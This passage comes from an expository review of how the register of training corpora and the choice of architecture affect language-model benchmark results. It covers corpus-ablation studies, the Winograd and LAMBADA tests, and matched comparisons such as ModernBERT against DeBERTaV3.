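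News also did badly in an earlier experiment, though "news" meant something different there. In *Cloze-driven Pretraining of Self-attention Networks*, Baevski, Edunov and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer to predict each word from the words on both sides of it, then fine-tuned it on the GLUE tasks. The average GLUE score was 80.8 after pretraining on 4.5 billion tokens of web text and 77.3 after pretraining on the same amount of news. Even 562 million tokens of web text gave 79.9. The model pretrained on news also scored lower on a task whose sentences came from newswire (83.8 against 87.3 for web text), the opposite of what we would expect if a closer match in register simply meant a higher score.

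Baevski and colleagues offered a likely reason. Their news corpus consisted of single sentences averaging 23 words, while the web examples were paragraphs averaging 50 words. The news model was therefore never trained on consecutive sentences, and it did worst on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 54.2%, against 65.7% for the web model trained on the same number of tokens. Their discussion gives the gap as 14 points, which fits their results only if the web model is the one trained on 18 billion tokens. The news model scored slightly higher than the web model on film-review sentiment, where each example is one sentence.

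However, news also lost 2.7 points on judging the grammar of single sentences, where paragraphs should matter less. The researchers had also added twenty copies of English Wikipedia to the web corpus, about 14% of the whole, which gave it another advantage. When they cut books and Wikipedia into blocks of 512 tokens to even out the length of the examples, the average fell from 79.7 to 78.9, so longer stretches of text didn't always help. They could have separated register from structure by training on the web corpus split into single sentences, but they did not run that experiment.

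Myntti and colleagues trained on whole web documents, so lost paragraphs can't explain the later result. News still did badly, at least when it was a model's only training data.

de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, found the opposite in Norwegian. They first trained a transformer with seven billion weights on a general corpus of 40 billion words that left out publishers' copyrighted books and newspapers. They then continued training it for 10,000 more steps on one additional collection at a time, and compared each result with the starting model on 28 tasks in Norwegian. Newspapers raised the average score by 6.37% and non-fiction books by 3.22%, while fiction lowered it by 1.40%. Fiction did produce the model that wrote the most varied text.

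Myntti and colleagues remark on the disagreement, and several differences in design could account for it. The researchers in Finland trained a model only on news, while those in Norway gave news to a model that had already learned from a broad mixture. A register may work poorly as the whole corpus but well as an addition. The tests also differed, as the Norwegian set includes summarising, translating and correcting grammar, while the English set consists entirely of multiple-choice questions. The general Norwegian corpus also contained English, other Scandinavian languages and program code, so extra training on newspapers gave the model more Norwegian as well as more news.

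In the Norwegian study, no model was trained for another 10,000 steps on the general corpus, so part of the 6.37% may come from extra training of any kind. But extra training can't be the whole explanation, because the same number of extra steps on fiction lowered the score.

### An encyclopedia against everyday talk

Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026), in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, used far less text, so they could train many more models. One corpus was the 1911 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose articles open with lines like "QUINSY, a common term for acute suppurative tonsillitis". The other was the BabyLM 2026 corpus, a mixture of talk to children, dialogue, transcribed speech and simple Wikipedia, with lines like "does the monkey know how to drive the train?" Britannica averages 1,089 words per document and 20 per sentence, while BabyLM averages 8.6 and 7.5.

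The researchers took a sample of 10 million words and another of 37 million words from each corpus. They trained two or three large transformers of different designs on each sample, with 360 to 705 million weights, and then small networks with 58 million. Some of the small networks learned from the text alone. Others learned by distillation, which means they were also trained to match the large networks' predictions.

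Two of the tests gave opposite rankings. On BLiMP, the grammar test, guessing gives 50%. Entity Tracking describes a series of actions, such as putting things into boxes and moving them about, and the model must pick the right description of the outcome. Guessing gives 20%. The small networks scored as follows:

| Words and method | BLiMP, Britannica | BLiMP, BabyLM | Entity Tracking, Britannica | Entity Tracking, BabyLM |
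|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million, text alone | 63.0 | 69.9 | 26.1 | 23.1 |
| 10 million, distillation | 64.7 | 71.8 | 37.1 | 14.8 |
| 37 million, text alone | 64.7 | 74.6 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| 37 million, distillation | 66.0 | 76.3 | 21.8 | 17.1 |

Those scores come from one random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Vaira and colleagues repeated all the runs with a second seed. Over both seeds, models trained on BabyLM scored higher in all 20 matched comparisons on BLiMP, and models trained on Britannica scored higher in 18 of 20 on Entity Tracking. For the distilled small network, BabyLM's lead on BLiMP averaged 7.6 points with 10 million words and 10.6 with 37 million, and varied by about a point or less between the seeds. Britannica's lead on Entity Tracking averaged 19.6 points with 10 million words and 4.9 with 37 million.

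The grammar result is solid for this pair of corpora, but the Entity Tracking result is less so. With 37 million words, the small Britannica networks scored only about two points above guessing and the BabyLM networks scored below it, so the gap is hardly evidence that either had learned to keep track of boxes. More Britannica text also lowered the distilled network's score from 37.1% to 21.8%, which is odd if encyclopedic prose teaches the skill. Much of the large gap at 10 million words comes from distillation, because the gap between networks trained on the text alone was three points, and with the second seed the BabyLM network scored 6.5 points higher.

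The BabyLM models had the advantage of more training steps, because the same number of words became 1.37 times as many tokens in BabyLM as in Britannica. Vaira and colleagues therefore retrained four of the BabyLM models on 10 million words, stopping each after as many steps as its Britannica counterpart had taken. BabyLM still led on BLiMP in all four comparisons, by 5.5 to 7.5 points. Britannica still led on Entity Tracking in three, by 5.6, 11.1 and 20.7 points, but BabyLM led by 1.3 points in the fourth, the small network trained on text alone. This control used only one seed.

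Vaira and colleagues suggest that an encyclopedia helps with boxes because its long passages, which stay on one topic and often refer back to the same things, resemble what the test demands. They offer this as a guess, and they can't check it because the two corpora differ in almost every respect.

The grammar result may also depend on vocabulary. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) describes a 2021 finding that RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, judged grammar better after training on speech to children than on a similar amount of Wikipedia. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025), Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues repeated this comparison with two training objectives, three languages and three grammar tests, and the Wikipedia models did better in most cases. They then wrote a new test that accounts for how often its words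 occur in each training corpus, and speech to children still gave no advantage. The comparison with Britannica does not control for word frequency. BLiMP's sentences use present-day vocabulary, some of it presumably rare in a work from 1911, so part of BabyLM's lead may come from vocabulary rather than grammar.

The order of sentences also matters, at least within a conversation. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa on 29 million words of talk to children. Changing the order of utterances within conversations affected the results, but arranging the whole corpus by the child's age, so that simpler talk came first, did not. They also compared subtitles, Wikipedia and a BabyLM mixture, and concluded that talk to children has no unique value as training text.

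### Taking one kind of text away

Training on a single register shows what a model can learn from that register alone. Developers of large models usually want to know what the register contributes to a mixture, which they can test by removing it. Longpre and colleagues did this with The Pile. They sorted its sources into nine groups and pretrained a 1.5-billion-weight transformer on the corpus minus each group in turn. They then fine-tuned every model on the same set of questions and tested it on 27 question-answering datasets.

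Removing Common Crawl, 27% of the text, lowered the average score by 4.8%. Removing books, 7% of the text, lowered it by 2.7%, whereas removing all the code, 19%, made almost no difference. The amount of text removed therefore did not determine how far the score fell. Removing the medical papers of PubMed lowered the score on biomedical questions by 5.8%, as one would expect. But removing academic papers raised the score on academic questions by 2.2%, and removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues think that general web pages and books cover so many topics that they can replace the specialised sources. They seem to have replaced Wikipedia in this way, since removing it lowered the average score by only 0.3%.

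The smaller changes in score may be unreliable, because each model was trained only once. Removing social media, about 1% of the corpus, raised the score on academic questions by 3.5% and lowered it on web questions by 3.7%. All nine removals lowered the score on web questions by at least 2.5%, which suggests that the model trained on the full corpus did well on them by chance.

For many languages, Wikipedia is the only clean text available, and the choice of corpus then matters much more. In *Pre-training Data Quality and Quantity for a Low-Resource Language*, Micallef, Gatt and colleagues (2022) trained BERT models for Maltese, whose Wikipedia has fewer than two million tokens. A model trained only on Wikipedia scored 54.0 on classifying the sentiment of news comments and social media posts. A model trained on their new corpus of 467 million tokens, which includes news, law, parliamentary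 debates and blogs, scored 79.0.

That comparison changes both the amount and the kind of text, so they also trained a model on a mixture with exactly as many sentences as the Wikipedia corpus. The mixture gave better results on sentiment and part-of-speech tagging, and slightly worse results on parsing. The Wikipedia model was clearly better only on recognising names, where the test sentences also came from Wikipedia. That test is small, with a few hundred labelled sentences for training and testing together, and scores varied by two to four points between runs.

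A study of Québec French shows that an apparent effect of register can turn out to be something narrower. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) continued the training of nine existing models on Québec text, always with 30 million tokens. Their main test asked for the meanings of regional expressions. The model that gained most, which has 1.35 billion weights, scored 27.5% before the extra training. Formal text (literature, Wikipedia and news) raised its score to 35.7%, while informal text (forums, comments and speech) raised it only to 28.2%. Mixtures scored in between, and their scores rose with the share of formal text, so formality seemed to be the cause.

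Khan and colleagues then removed one genre at a time from the full mixture and replaced it with an equal amount of text from the others. Without literature, the score fell from 33.7% to 28.3%. Without Wikipedia, the largest source, it was 33.8%, and without news it was 34.8%. So the benefit came from literary text, and formal mixtures had done well because they contained more of it. Khan and colleagues suspect that old public-domain books preserve the traditional expressions in the test. They trained only a small set of added weights and froze the original ones, so a full retraining might give different results.

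Perplexity alone would have been misleading here. Removing the literature lowered perplexity on held-out Québec text from 15.91 to 10.46, the best value of any version, but the model lost nearly all it had learned about the expressions. Khan and colleagues attributed the lower perplexity to the simpler text that remained. Doubling the training text to 60 million tokens, with the same proportions of formal and informal text, raised the expression score by 0.1 points.

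### A checklist for comparing corpora

A fair comparison of corpora needs the same architecture, objective and tuning, and several less obvious things besides.

1. Count tokens as well as words. Ten million words gave 14.2 million tokens in Britannica and 19.5 million in BabyLM. Equalising the number of training steps, as Vaira and colleagues did, removes the difference in training time, but BabyLM still offered more distinct text. Trimming the larger corpus to the same number of tokens would remove that difference too, at the price of unequal word counts.

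2. Record how many times the model goes through each corpus. Rare registers run out. In the study by Myntti and colleagues, the interviews and speeches repeated about three times and the lyrics about five. They cite evidence that up to four passes do little harm, and note that the lyrics model was already poor during its first passes. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a study of Armenian, found that repeating the data continued to improve loss through eight passes, with a smaller gain at each doubling. Repetition is therefore unlikely to ruin a model, but a repeated corpus isn't equivalent to fresh text. In the Norwegian experiment, the fiction collection had 5.3 billion words and the newspapers 9.0 billion, so the same number of steps repeated the fiction roughly 1.7 times as often.

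3. Check where documents begin and end. Vaira and colleagues trained on slices of 128 tokens. A slice of Britannica usually falls inside one article, while a slice of BabyLM holds seven or eight unrelated snippets on average. Markers for the beginning and end of documents make up 12% of BabyLM's tokens and about 0.1% of Britannica's. A useful control is to shuffle the sentences of the corpus with long documents and train on it again. If its advantage disappears, the cause was continuity and not register.

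4. Decide what to do about the tokenizer. A separate tokenizer for each corpus suits each text, but changes the vocabulary along with the corpus. A shared one may split the words of one corpus into more pieces. de la Rosa and colleagues trained tokenizers on both their general and their extended corpus, found that the number of tokens per word differed by only 0.0013, and used one for all models. Vaira and colleagues had a separate tokenizer for each corpus, so their results include its effect.

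5. Choose the tests, and the way of averaging them, before looking at the scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* points out that developers already adjust their data selection to standard benchmarks, whether or not they say so. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) describes a method that trains small models on many mixtures of web topics and formats and predicts the best proportions, but "best" there means best for MMLU and HellaSwag.

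The way test scores are averaged can change the ranking of the corpora. Myntti and colleagues used software that counts each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate test, so MMLU dominates the default average. They corrected for this by counting MMLU once. Under the default average, the model trained on informational description ranks first of all 19, ahead of those trained on FineWeb and on every mixture, and news moves ahead of narrative.

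## Two early cases: Winograd schemas and LAMBADA

Winograd schemas and LAMBADA are two tests on which the language models of their day did little or no better than guessing. Within a few years, other models did far better on both. Because the new models differed from the old ones in size, training text and design all at once, the improvement alone doesn't show why the old models failed, or whether they lacked common sense or the memory to follow a story, as it was natural to conclude.

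### Winograd schemas and how to score them

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, which determines what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the pronoun refers to the trophy. With "small" in place of "big", it refers to the suitcase. Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed such questions in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. They chose the words so that co-occurrence counts from a large corpus would help little, since both trophies and suitcases can be small. The standard set has 273 questions with two candidate answers each, so guessing scores 50%. The best system before 2018 scored 52.8%, using annotated knowledge bases.

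Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, turned the question into one that any language model can answer. They put each candidate in place of the pronoun and chose the version that the model found more probable. They tried two scores for a candidate c:

full(c) = P(whole sentence with c in place of the pronoun)

partial(c) = P(words after c | words up to and including c)

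The full score favours common words. A model that has rarely seen "trophy" may give "suitcase" a higher score however the sentence ends. The partial score takes the candidate as given and measures only how likely "is too big" is to follow it. On the 273 questions, the partial score did better for all ten networks that Trinh and Le compared. One network answered 53.8% correctly with the full score and 56.4% with the partial score.

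### Wikipedia, old books and chosen stories

That network was a word-level LSTM, apparently trained on Project Gutenberg's books. Trinh and Le add in a footnote that a transformer trained on Wikipedia scored 54.1%. Someone who saw only that number might have concluded that transformers could not do this kind of reasoning.

They then changed the training text. They ranked the documents of Common Crawl by how many runs of one to four words each shared with the test questions, with longer runs counting for more, and kept the top 0.1%. This gave nearly a million documents, which they named STORIES because most of them are stories. In the top-ranked document, a boy whips a pony that won't jump a gate, and "he" and "him" refer sometimes to the boy and sometimes to the pony. A word-level LSTM trained on STORIES scored 62.6%, slightly more than the 61.5% scored by an ensemble of ten networks trained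 on the other corpora.

| Model | Training text | Accuracy | Distance above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Wikipedia | 54.1% | 1.4 standard errors |
| Word-level LSTM | Gutenberg books (apparently) | 56.4% | 2.1 standard errors |
| Word-level LSTM | STORIES | 62.6% | 4.2 standard errors |

The last column matters because a score on 273 questions is only a rough measurement. The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.0 points for p = 0.5 and n = 273. About 95% of models guessing at random would therefore score between 44% and 56%. The transformer is inside that range, the Gutenberg network just outside it, and the STORIES network well outside it.

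The difference between two models' scores is even noisier, with a standard error of about 4.2 points if their errors were unrelated. The 2.3-point gap between the transformer and the Gutenberg network is therefore no evidence of a real difference. The 6.2-point gap between the two LSTMs is 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance, and the 8.5-point gap between the STORIES network and the transformer is 2.0 standard errors, which is borderline.

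These models answered the same questions, however, so their errors are probably related, and a paired test would be more sensitive. It uses only the questions on which two models disagree. The two LSTMs' scores differ by 17 questions. That gap is significant at the usual 5% level if they disagreed on 75 questions or fewer, but Trinh and Le don't report how often the LSTMs disagreed.

They do report that STORIES gave the best score for both word-level and character-level networks, on this test and on another set of pronoun questions. The corpus therefore probably had a real effect, though the size of that effect is uncertain. The 62.6% score is probably too high, because they used the test questions (without the answers) to choose the text, and because they trained at least three word-level networks on STORIES and reported one score. It isn't clear that narrative itself helped, since Gutenberg's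 books also contain many stories.

A year later, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presented GPT-2, a transformer with 1.5 billion weights trained on 8 million web pages. It scored 70.7% with the same substitution method, 16.6 points more than the footnote's Wikipedia transformer, or about four standard errors. The researchers found only one question whose answer was given away in the web pages. So the transformer architecture had not limited the earlier score to 54%. We still can't say that training on Wikipedia had, because GPT-2's training text differed in amount as well as kind (Radford's team had removed all Wikipedia pages), and the model very probably differed in size.

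### How much of the later progress was common sense?

Large pretrained transformers had passed 90% on the Winograd questions by 2019, according to *WinoWhat* (2025). In *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020), Emami, Trischler and colleagues checked whether models did better on questions that resembled their training text. For each question, they searched the training corpora for a sentence with the same two predicates close together, such as "couldn't lift" followed shortly by "was so heavy".

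BERT, after fine-tuning on similar puzzles, correctly answered 79.2% of the 53 questions that had a match and 69.5% of the 220 that had none. RoBERTa correctly answered 91.7% of the 252 questions with a match and 85.7% of the 21 without. RoBERTa's training text included STORIES, which Trinh and Le had selected for its overlap with these questions, so it isn't surprising that nearly all of them had a match.

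Emami and colleagues call both differences significant, but the groups seem too small for that. The standard error of BERT's 9.7-point gap is about 6.4 points, and RoBERTa's gap depends on three wrong answers out of 21. The better evidence is that both models also did better on matched questions in two larger sets of pronoun puzzles, but as the researchers point out, those questions may have been easier for some other reason. Both models scored far above chance on the Winograd questions without a match.

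Exact copies of the test questions, which were common on web pages about the test, gave no clear advantage. This makes sense, because a copy leaves the pronoun ambiguous. A sentence about a man who couldn't lift a woman because "she" was so heavy is much more useful, since "she" can only refer to the woman.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, were more sceptical of the progress. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 puzzles written by crowd workers, and tested it on 272 Winograd questions. It answered 89.71% of the questions correctly, but got both sentences right in only 79.41% of the pairs. Those figures imply 28 wrong answers, each in a different pair. In each of these pairs the model chose the same candidate twice, so the word that should have changed the answer did not change its choice.

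They also deleted both candidates from the sentence, leaving fragments such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and had the model choose between the candidates. Nobody could solve such a question by reasoning, yet the model got 60.7% right, so some questions must contain other clues. In one, for example, the word "unnecessary" goes more naturally with crutches than with ankles.

Finally, Elazar and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct candidate, hid the special word, and compared the probabilities of the two possible words. RoBERTa-large scored 73.9% on the Winograd questions but 54.9% on WinoGrande, where it got both sentences right in only 12.5% of pairs. Guessing would give 25%, and the lower score means the model often preferred the same word in both sentences. Elazar and colleagues concluded that pretraining had taught these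 models little common sense and that fine-tuning explained most of the progress.

The WinoGrande result is weaker support for this than it seems, because WinoGrande excludes questions that were easy for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. But the criticism still affects how to read the whole history of the test. A rising score can mean that the model reasons better, that the training text now contains more sentences like the questions, or that fine-tuning taught the model to exploit clues in the wording.

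### LAMBADA: novels in training, novels in the test

With Winograd schemas, a poor match between training text and test was a plausible cause of failure. *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016) largely ruled out that cause for its own test from the start. It used passages of about 75 words from unpublished novels, and the model had to predict the last word. In one passage, a woman tells a man that he only has to click the shutter, and at the end he throws away his cigarette and takes the "camera".

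The LAMBADA researchers kept a passage only if two people in a row guessed its exact final word from the rest of the passage and nobody in a further group guessed it from the last sentence alone. About one passage in 25 met both conditions, leaving 10,022. A model therefore has to use the earlier sentences to predict the word.

The LAMBADA paper trained several kinds of model on 203 million words of novels from the same collection as the test passages, leaving out the novels those passages came from. The models were an n-gram table, the same table with a memory of recent words, a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a memory network, which can look back at stored text. None scored above 0.1%. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage scored 7.3%, because almost half of the answers are names.

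As a control, the researchers tested the same models on 5,000 unfiltered passages of the same length from the same test novels. The LSTM got 21.9% of the last words right and the n-gram table 19.1%. The models had learned from novels and could predict them reasonably well, so register did not cause the failure.

Paperno and colleagues suspected that models would need a longer-term memory and some ability to reason about its contents. But the way they chose the passages provides another explanation for why models failed. Before showing any passage to people, they ran four simple language models over it and discarded it if any of them gave the right word a probability of 0.00175 or more. The four were n-gram, recurrent and feed-forward models, much like those they tested later. They acknowledge that standard language models were "bound to fail on it by design".

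The filtering also made the answer more likely to be a word that appears earlier in the passage. This is true of more than 80% of LAMBADA items, but only 14% of the control passages. A model trained on ordinary novels learns that the last word of a sentence is usually new to the passage. Although the training and test text matched in register, they differed in a way that was decisive for this task.

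### Training on the task instead of on the text

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, treated LAMBADA as a question-answering task in which the answer is a word from the passage. They collected 1.8 million passages from the same book collection, all with a last word that also appeared earlier in the passage. They used these to train "neural readers", which are recurrent networks that read a passage in both directions and use attention to choose a word from it. The best one scored 49.0% on LAMBADA.

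| Model | What it learned to predict | LAMBADA | Unfiltered control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM of Paperno and colleagues | Every next word in novels | 0% | 21.9% |
| Most frequent word in the passage, leaving out words like "the" | Nothing (a fixed rule) | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| LSTM of Chu and colleagues, answers limited to the passage | Every next word in the selected passages | 9.2% | 2.4% |
| Best neural reader | The last word, chosen from the passage | 49.0% | 9.3% |
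| One human reader | | 86% | 36% |

The new passages and the restriction on answers account for little of the gain, because an LSTM with both scored only 9.2%, less than the rule of choosing the most frequent word. The rest of the gain came from the change of task (the readers learned only to find the last word), from the readers' design, or from both. The design certainly mattered, because with the same passages and task, the readers scored between 21.7% and 49.0%. One reader gained 10.4 points when the researchers made it use the same internal representation for a word in the passage and for that word as an answer.

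*Universal Transformers* (2018) evaluates a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. Later papers give its LAMBADA scores as 19% when the task is next-word prediction and 56% when it is reading comprehension. The design was much the same in both cases, so the task made most of the difference.

The best reader scored only 9.3% on the control passages, less than half the original LSTM's score, because it could only answer with a word already in the passage. Its gain on LAMBADA therefore did not reflect a better ability to predict text in general. It also did well mainly on the easier LAMBADA items. Chu and colleagues sorted 100 passages by what a person needs in order to answer them. The reader got 84% right when keeping track of who was speaking was enough, but 38% when the answer required working out what a pronoun referred to and 21% when it required outside knowledge.

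The 86% figure for human accuracy comes from one person answering 100 passages, so its standard error is about 3.5 points. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists human accuracy as above 95%.

### GPT-2 and a much smaller rival

GPT-2 scored 63.24% on LAMBADA without any training on the task. Like the models that failed in 2016, it was trained to predict the next word, and its training text was web pages rather than novels. A model could therefore score far better with the same objective, and its training text did not have to match the register of the test.

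Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were words that could have continued the sentence but could not have ended it. Radford and colleagues therefore excluded very common words such as "the", which raised the score from 52.66% to 63.24%. They also used a version of the test without the original preprocessing, so the questions differed slightly from those of 2016. Overlap with the training text made little difference. Leaving out every passage that shared an eight-word run with the training web pages lowered the score only to 62.9%.

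Larger models did better on LAMBADA. Radford and colleagues trained four transformers on the same web pages, with 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion weights. The models scored 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2% respectively. Comparing GPT-2 with a small recurrent network therefore provides little evidence about the two architectures.

A model smaller than GPT-2 could match its score on LAMBADA. Cheng and Erk (2020), in *Attending to Entities for Better Text Understanding*, built a reader from recurrent layers and attention, and trained some of the attention to link words that refer to the same person or thing. The model had 96 million weights, including a frozen pretrained network that supplied its word representations. It averaged 63.71% over four runs, which is a tie with GPT-2 because the standard error on 5,153 test passages is about 0.7 points. Training the attention on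 these links raised the average by 2.3 points. On the 21 development passages that Chu and colleagues had marked as needing a reader to work out a reference, the gain was about 13.5 points. It was about 5 points where the answer was a person and less than one point where the answer was not a name. Cheng and Erk did not compare their model with BERT or RoBERTa, because both had been pretrained on the book collection from which the LAMBADA passages come.

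Three different changes raised the score on LAMBADA: training on the task itself, a larger model with more varied text, and direct training in who is who. None of these papers isolates the effect of architecture, since none compares an LSTM and a transformer that match in everything else, including the scoring rule. The LSTM's score of zero in 2016 and GPT-2's later success therefore don't show whether an LSTM can do the task.

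### Where the two tests stand now

The original Winograd questions have been too easy for strong models since about 2019. RoBERTa's 91.2% was close to the human score of 92% or more that OpenAI listed that year. WinoGrande is now the usual version and is still difficult for small models. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) lists three transformers with about a billion weights each that scored 51.2%, 53.3% and 54.9% on it, little better than guessing.

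LAMBADA is now mainly a way to compare small models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses it because earlier work had found that scores differed clearly between models of different sizes and training data. Many of these comparisons still mix several possible causes. Two of the billion-weight transformers scored 53.5% and 45.1%, but one had learned from 100 billion tokens of The Pile and the other from 74 billion tokens of a different collection. *Llamba* (2025) compares the LAMBADA scores of recurrent networks, transformers and hybrids of the two in one table, and lists the number of training tokens for each model because the numbers differ so much.

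Statistical practice has improved in at least one paper. *Manacá-1B* (2026) uses paired tests to compare small models on a Portuguese version of LAMBADA. The same kind of test would have shown whether the 17 questions gained by training on STORIES were due to chance.

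## Changing the architecture and keeping the corpus

Linzen's word counts for BERT and T5 showed that the public rankings of 2018 and 2019 had the same problem as the early results on Winograd schemas and LAMBADA. Linzen also estimated the counts for two models released in between. Where developers gave corpus sizes only in gigabytes, Linzen assumed that an English word averages 4.7 characters and is followed by a space or punctuation mark.

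| Model | Date of paper | Reported size | Estimated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | October 2018 | in words | 3.3 billion |
| XLNet | June 2019 | 78 GB | 13 billion |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 160 GB | 28 billion |
| T5 | October 2019 | 750 GB | 130 billion |

The pretraining corpora grew about fortyfold in twelve months, so a leaderboard with one score per model compares, in Linzen's words, "interactions of architectures, corpus sizes, and computational resources". That is good enough for an engineer who wants the best finished model. But a network that learned well from a few dozen million words would lose to T5, and the leaderboard would not show whether T5's architecture could learn as much from the same amount of text. Linzen proposed a standard pretraining corpus for all models, with separate leaderboards for progressively smaller portions of it. Some portions would hold fewer than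 100 million words, and 100 million is more than a person can expect to encounter before adulthood.

### Setting up a matched comparison

Both networks should read the same tokens in the same order, so that at any training step they have seen the same text. They need to share a tokenizer as well as a corpus, because the vocabulary alone can determine a test result. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* that T5's vocabulary had no curly braces, which makes program code harder for a model to read whatever its architecture.

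Size is harder to match, because it can mean the number of weights, the amount of arithmetic or the training time. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) compared a standard transformer of 223 million weights with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. The Universal Transformer had only 84 million weights but needed almost four times as much arithmetic. Shrinking it to match the standard transformer's arithmetic would have left it with even fewer weights. Researchers have to choose which quantity to hold equal, and should report the others.

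Each design also needs its own tuning, with the same number of trial runs. The usual settings, such as the learning rate, have often been refined over years on the standard transformer, so using them for every design favours it. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, and only two beat their starting one. The better of the two lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, while the standard transformer reached 2.182 after the same number of steps. Tuning closed about three-fifths of the gap, so the standard transformer had the lower loss with or without it, but its lead was larger without it.

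One training run per design is not enough, because scores vary with the random seed. A gap between designs means little unless it is clearly larger than the standard deviation of scores across seeds. The seeds should vary in pretraining as well as fine-tuning, although repeating pretraining takes a lot of compute and many studies skip it.

The researchers should test both networks at many points in training, because an architecture that learns quickly may lead at 100 billion tokens but trail at a trillion. A model saved partway through training usually does worse than it could because its learning rate is still high. For a fair comparison, the researchers should continue training briefly from each checkpoint while lowering the learning rate to zero.

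### Retraining ModernBERT on French text

ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 are encoders, transformers that turn text into representations for classification or search but don't generate text. DeBERTaV3 dates from 2021. Warner and colleagues presented ModernBERT in 2024 and reported that its base version averaged 88.4 on GLUE, against 88.1 for DeBERTaV3's. ModernBERT was the first encoder of that size to beat DeBERTaV3. Among the large versions, DeBERTaV3 scored higher, 91.4 to 90.4.

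ModernBERT was trained on two trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. Its biggest leads were in code search, where it scored 56.4 on one test and DeBERTaV3 scored 17.5. Warner and colleagues expected this because no other model in the comparison had code in its training text. It was less clear whether the 0.3-point lead on GLUE came from the design or the text, and they did not release the corpus.

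Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) tested this in French in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*. They trained a base-size ModernBERT with the same corpus and tokenizer as CamemBERTaV2, an existing DeBERTaV3 model. The corpus was public and contained 275 billion tokens, nearly all web text. They also included an older RoBERTa-style model trained on that corpus, and trained a second ModernBERT on a larger, more carefully filtered one. They tuned the fine-tuning settings for each model on each task. The table gives the average and spread of five fine-tuning runs.

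| French task | RoBERTa design | DeBERTaV3 design | ModernBERT, same corpus | ModernBERT, filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising names (F1) | 91.99 ± 0.96 | 93.40 ± 0.62 | 92.03 ± 0.14 | 91.80 ± 0.47 |
| Answering questions (F1) | 80.39 ± 0.36 | 83.04 ± 0.19 | 81.34 ± 0.35 | 81.11 ± 0.26 |
| Answering questions (exact match) | 61.35 ± 0.39 | 64.29 ± 0.31 | 61.47 ± 0.46 | 62.07 ± 0.44 |
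| Sentiment of product reviews | 95.07 ± 0.11 | 95.63 ± 0.16 | 95.18 ± 0.20 | 95.04 ± 0.09 |
| Recognising paraphrases | 92.00 ± 0.24 | 93.06 ± 0.45 | 92.79 ± 0.22 | 92.55 ± 0.54 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 81.75 ± 0.62 | 84.82 ± 0.54 | 83.28 ± 0.34 | 83.66 ± 0.67 |

On the shared corpus, DeBERTaV3 came first on every task, reversing the published ranking of the base-size models. It clearly led ModernBERT on question answering (1.7 points by F1, 2.8 by exact match) and on judging whether one sentence follows from another (1.5 points). On paraphrases it led by 0.27 points, less than the spread of its own scores. ModernBERT beat the RoBERTa design except at recognising names, where its 0.04-point lead amounts to a tie. Moving ModernBERT to the filtered corpus changed no score by more than 0.6 points. Antoun and colleagues suspect that the French tests may be too easy to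 show the benefit of better training text.

DeBERTaV3 went through the corpus once, while ModernBERT trained on a trillion tokens, or more than three passes. DeBERTaV3's lead is more impressive given that it trained on about a quarter as many tokens. But it used about 2,700 hours of GPU time, compared with about 1,300 for ModernBERT, which trained more than seven times as fast per token. Much of that speed comes from software optimisations that DeBERTaV3's code lacked. In 1,300 hours, DeBERTaV3 would have got through about half of the corpus. It might still have won, since its scores rose faster than ModernBERT's from early in training.

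The reversal is good evidence that the English ranking doesn't reflect the designs alone, but it doesn't show that the corpus caused ModernBERT's lead in English. The French study also changed the language, the tests and the tokenizer. A direct check would train DeBERTaV3 on ModernBERT's English corpus. DeBERTaV3 learned from a different objective (spotting words that another network had swapped in), so its French lead isn't due to architecture alone either. The study pretrained each design once, so the five runs per score repeat only the fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, some ModernBERT runs failed to converge on question answering, and the final version was very sensitive to the learning rate. Using one fixed learning rate for every model could therefore have produced a much larger gap.

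### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere made a similar comparison for models that write text. They started from Olmo 3, a transformer with about seven billion weights. In three quarters of its layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. They replaced those layers with recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers and kept full attention in the rest, because recurrent networks are weak at exact recall.

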